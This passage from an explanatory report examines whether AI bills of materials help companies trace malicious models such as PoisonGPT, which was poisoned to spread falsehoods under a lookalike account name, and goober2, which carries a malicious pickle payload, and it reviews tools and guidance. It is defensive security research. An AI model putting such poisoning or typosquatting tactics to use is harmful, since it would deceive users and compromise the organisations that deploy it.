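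Even when a system has been recorded, the entry for its model may be wrong. A person typing PoisonGPT's first address, EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B, might "correct" the spelling to EleutherAI and record the genuine model instead. Automatic recording avoids this mistake, but the entry can still go out of date. If a chatbot fetches the latest revision of its model each time it restarts, the model can change without the company releasing anything.

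This matters for models like the two from Mir2k, whose uploader added the harmful command only in a later revision. An AI BOM made before that change would list the earlier revision, even if the chatbot had since downloaded the harmful one. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency and 17 partner organizations, calls for a new SBOM with each version or update of the software, but a company might not realize that the model had changed. Ngo, who works at Microsoft, recommends generating AI BOMs at several points in a model's life, which would help if one of those points is when the model loads. A simpler solution is to specify the full commit hash in the program, so that the model can't change unnoticed.

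All four warnings included the names of the malicious repositories, so someone could search by name, comparing them with the `purl` in each entry. Searching by hash would have worked much less well, because AI BOM tools typically record SHA-256 hashes of model files, and none of the warnings included one.

The last premise depends mostly on how Calder organizes its AI BOMs. If it keeps 200 of them in one database, an employee can search them all for "mithril-security" in a few minutes, but the search could take days if half are email attachments from suppliers. The entries also have to follow the same format. The sample entry in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's type as `ai-model`, which isn't a standard CycloneDX type, so a search limited to `machine-learning-model`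 would miss it. The public databases of malicious software don't seem to cover hub models, so no program would start the search automatically.

| Case | Likely to be in a recorded system? | Best identifier in the warning | Would an AI BOM have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT | Possibly | Two repository names | Yes, if the entry had the exact account name |
| baller423/goober2 | Unlikely | Repository name | Probably not |
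| ReversingLabs' two models | Very unlikely | Two repository names | Almost certainly not |
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | Unlikely | Seven repository names | Probably not |

Even for PoisonGPT, the benefit of an AI bill of materials is hypothetical, because there is no evidence that any company used the model in a product. The Mir2k models are a more realistic example, since they were working language models with far more recorded downloads.

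### Models inside products

The best argument for AI BOMs is that they can help companies that never downloaded the malicious model themselves. Suppose Calder buys its chatbot from a supplier that fine-tuned PoisonGPT and runs the result on its own servers. Calder could search all 400 of its machines and all its logs without finding anything. If the supplier had given Calder an AI BOM that listed the parent model, Calder could find the problem by searching the BOM for that model's name.

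The customer often has no other way to check. The hashes won't match after fine-tuning, and the supplier is unlikely to let customers examine the weights. Calder could ask the chatbot who first landed on the moon, but it would only think to do that if it already suspected PoisonGPT.

But everyone in the chain has to record the parent model correctly. If the supplier had started from somebody else's fine-tuned version of PoisonGPT, and that person had described it only as "a GPT-J model", the supplier's AI BOM wouldn't mention PoisonGPT, even though it would be accurate as far as the supplier knew.

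The law gives customers limited help with this. As CISA notes, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. They don't have to give it to customers, however, and most of the Act's requirements don't apply until December 2027. It's also unclear whether the SBOM must list a model's weights. CISA's guidance covers AI software but allows an SBOM to leave out "non-code files", and a supplier could argue that a file of numbers isn't code.

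AI BOMs also suit altered weights because the harm can come years after the download. Calder learned of the privacy-filter attack four months late, after it had lost the logs that would have identified one of the infected laptops. But a company that had kept its AI BOM up to date could use it to find an altered model in a product even years later.

### Models that someone tried only once

The main objection is that a model can cause harm before anyone writes an inventory. An engineer might load goober2 on a laptop to try it out, giving the attacker a connection within seconds, and delete it that afternoon, so the model would never become part of a system that an AI BOM describes. Of the five exposed machines in Calder's privacy-filter search, only the training server might have appeared in an ordinary AI BOM, and only if somebody had been building a product there.

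An empty search result could even mislead the company. According to CISA, the recipient of a good SBOM should be able to conclude that a newly reported vulnerability doesn't affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the affected component. This is reasonable for a flaw in a finished product, but it would be a serious mistake for a password stealer, which can infect the laptop of the engineer who built the product without being in the product itself.

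Software can discover AI components automatically, but only those that leave evidence in source code or related data. Snyk, a security company, creates AI BOMs by scanning its customers' source code. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) reports that the company analyzed about 1.39 million code repositories from 3,044 customer accounts in June 2026, so automatic discovery is clearly practical at a large scale. Such a scan might find a saved program that names goober2, but it would probably miss a `git clone` command that an engineer typed on a laptop.

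Radanliev and colleagues' system works closer to the moment of harm. It runs in the same container as a data analysis, intercepts attempts to load a model, and records the file's hash, so it could catch a model that someone loads only once, even if they delete it afterwards. But the researchers designed it for secure environments that handle sensitive data such as health records, where staff already have to run their work in approved containers. Engineers usually try out new models in less controlled environments.

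Recording models at a proxy repository is a better solution. If everyone at Calder has to download models through one company server, that server can record each model's name, revision and file hashes before the engineer receives it. The server would have a record of goober2 even if the engineer tried it for only ten minutes, provided Calder also blocked direct connections to Hugging Face.

This answers the objection, but a record of everything staff have fetched is a download log, whatever format it uses. Calder could sensibly keep both kinds of record, using the proxy's log to find people who tried a model and AI BOMs to find products that contain one. If it could keep only one, the log would have been more useful in three of the four cases in the table.

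### What researchers have tested

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AI BOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. On a standard scoring system, the average AI BOM scored 54.31 out of 100, and the best scored 68.7.

The models lost most of their points for missing information about things like limitations and ethical considerations, which doesn't matter when tracing copies of a malicious file. Every AI BOM had a name, a version and a purl. But the fields Erfan and colleagues counted don't appear to include file hashes or parent models, so a renamed copy or a fine-tuned version would be much harder to find.

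The generator they used gets its information from the model's page on the hub. Details on that page may disappear when Hugging Face removes a malicious model, so a company has to run the generator before then. The uploader also writes much of the page, so an AI BOM for privacy-filter would have repeated the description that the attacker copied from OpenAI, although the purl would still have shown the Open-OSS account.

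Other tools collect information from a company's own projects. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that produces SPDX entries and can record a Hugging Face model's revision and download location. It uses a language model to fill in fields that require a written description. The researchers tried it on eight open-source projects and rated 91% of the 124 fields as perfect or good. Fields with data copied directly from other software were consistently perfect, but the language model sometimes made things up. This is encouraging for tracing, because a program can copy names and revisions.

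*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that a developer might lie. Its platform trains the model itself, records the hashes of the starting model, the data and the results, and signs the AI BOM so that changes can be detected. Creating each AI BOM took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. But the platform runs only a few approved kinds of training with TensorFlow, so it couldn't have handled PoisonGPT or the malicious PyTorch files. It also doesn't record where anyone later uses the model.

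A signature or a hash can prove that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded it, but not that the file was safe to begin with. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which has 41 fields, including the repository, the commit and a SHA-256 hash of every file. In a test with three files, AIRS accepted a normal one, blocked one in an unsafe pickle format, and rejected one in which the researchers had altered a single byte.

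The format check would also have blocked the pickle file in goober2, preventing the attack instead of just recording it. The hash check would have caught PoisonGPT only if it used the hashes of EleutherAI's original. If Calder had downloaded PoisonGPT and recorded its hashes, the files would have matched every time.

Nathanson and colleagues had earlier designed a much broader AI BOM for people to fill in, but found that this was "unsustainable at scale" and that many answers relied on publishers' claims that nobody could verify. They then tried it on their laboratory's own AI platform and concluded that listing a system's components doesn't show whether the system is secure.

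Only Radanliev and colleagues measured something close to responding to a warning. Their system compared the 6,520 software components in 17 data analysis projects against public vulnerability databases and found 181 different vulnerabilities. About 96% of its matches were correct, and it found about 91% of the vulnerabilities it should have. It mostly missed components that were undocumented or had unclear version numbers.

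A commit hash is much less ambiguous than a version number, which might help a search for malicious models. But the system can find only problems that are in its databases, so it would probably have found none of the four malicious uploads.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking these records so that anyone who finds a flaw in one component can identify every model and system that depends on it. This could be very useful for finding products built on PoisonGPT. The paper explains how the method should work in four situations, including tracing a software flaw, but supports this with a comparison of features, not an experiment.

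None of these studies seems to have tested whether AI BOMs help security teams find copies of a model that a hub has removed. This wouldn't be difficult to test. Researchers could place 20 harmless stand-ins for malicious models around a company, some in products and others on laptops, then publish a warning and count how many the security team finds with and without AI BOMs.

### Official guidance and adoption

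Governments have started to recommend AI BOMs, but they haven't agreed on which fields are essential. The G7 guidance describes its roughly 50 elements as a minimum and also as "not mandatory". Friedman and Leiserson object that this doesn't set a real minimum, and that some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to record consistently. They want a shorter list that companies could adopt now. They are probably right that a shorter list is better, at least for finding malicious models. A company that recorded only the purl, file hashes, parent model and location of each system would be better prepared than one that filled in 40 other fields but left out the parent model.

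The G7 group acknowledges that an AI BOM isn't enough by itself, and says companies need to connect it to security advisories and to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Friedman and Leiserson note that the EU's AI Act requires detailed technical documentation for some systems but doesn't specifically require an AI BOM.

There is little good evidence about how many companies have AI BOMs. In June 2026, Friedman and Leiserson described practical use as "nascent", although they knew of more than one major contractor that claimed to use AI BOMs internally. Snyk's 3,044 accounts all belong to customers that had successfully run its AI BOM scan, so they can't show how common AI BOMs are among other companies.

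A survey of more than 650 senior security leaders in North America and Europe suggests that many companies overestimate how much they know about their own use of AI. According to Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026), 90% of the companies said they had visibility into their use of AI, but 59% had confirmed or suspected that staff were using AI without approval, so at least 49% reported both. ArmorCode sells security software and has an interest in finding such problems, and the survey didn't specifically cover AI BOMs. The finding is still relevant because an engineer might load a model like goober2 in an unapproved experiment.

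### The experience with Log4Shell

The closest real test of software inventories came in December 2021, with the discovery of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j. Many Java programs use this free component to keep logs, and companies urgently needed to know which of their programs contained it. ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned* reports that the flaw affected more than 35,000 Java packages, and that the response was slower because there was no list of Log4j's users or of the products that contained it.

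SBOMs apparently didn't help much, even though this seems like an ideal problem for them. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated the response. Tidelift, an open-source software company, quotes the board as saying that it had spoken with groups representing organizations that used SBOMs, and that "none reported having leveraged them" to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The board blamed inconsistent fields, missing version numbers and a lack of automation.

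The news site FedScoop put this more strongly, reporting that none of the nearly 80 organizations the Cyber Safety Review Board consulted had used software inventories to find Log4j. Some of those organizations didn't have SBOMs at all, so the figure partly reflects how rare SBOMs were. The board's *CSRB Log4J Key Findings and Recommendations Summary* still calls for better SBOM tools and for organizations to keep accurate inventories of their technology.

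SBOM tools have improved since then, so AI BOMs might do better in a similar emergency today. Models are also easier to list than Log4j in one respect, because a typical product contains a few models but may contain hundreds of small software components, some nested inside others. But a company looking for a malicious model may have only a blog post to work from, while companies looking for Log4j had a CVE number, a list of affected versions and the whole industry working on the problem. In its July 2026 guidance, CISA still listed matching SBOMs with security advisories as an area for future work.
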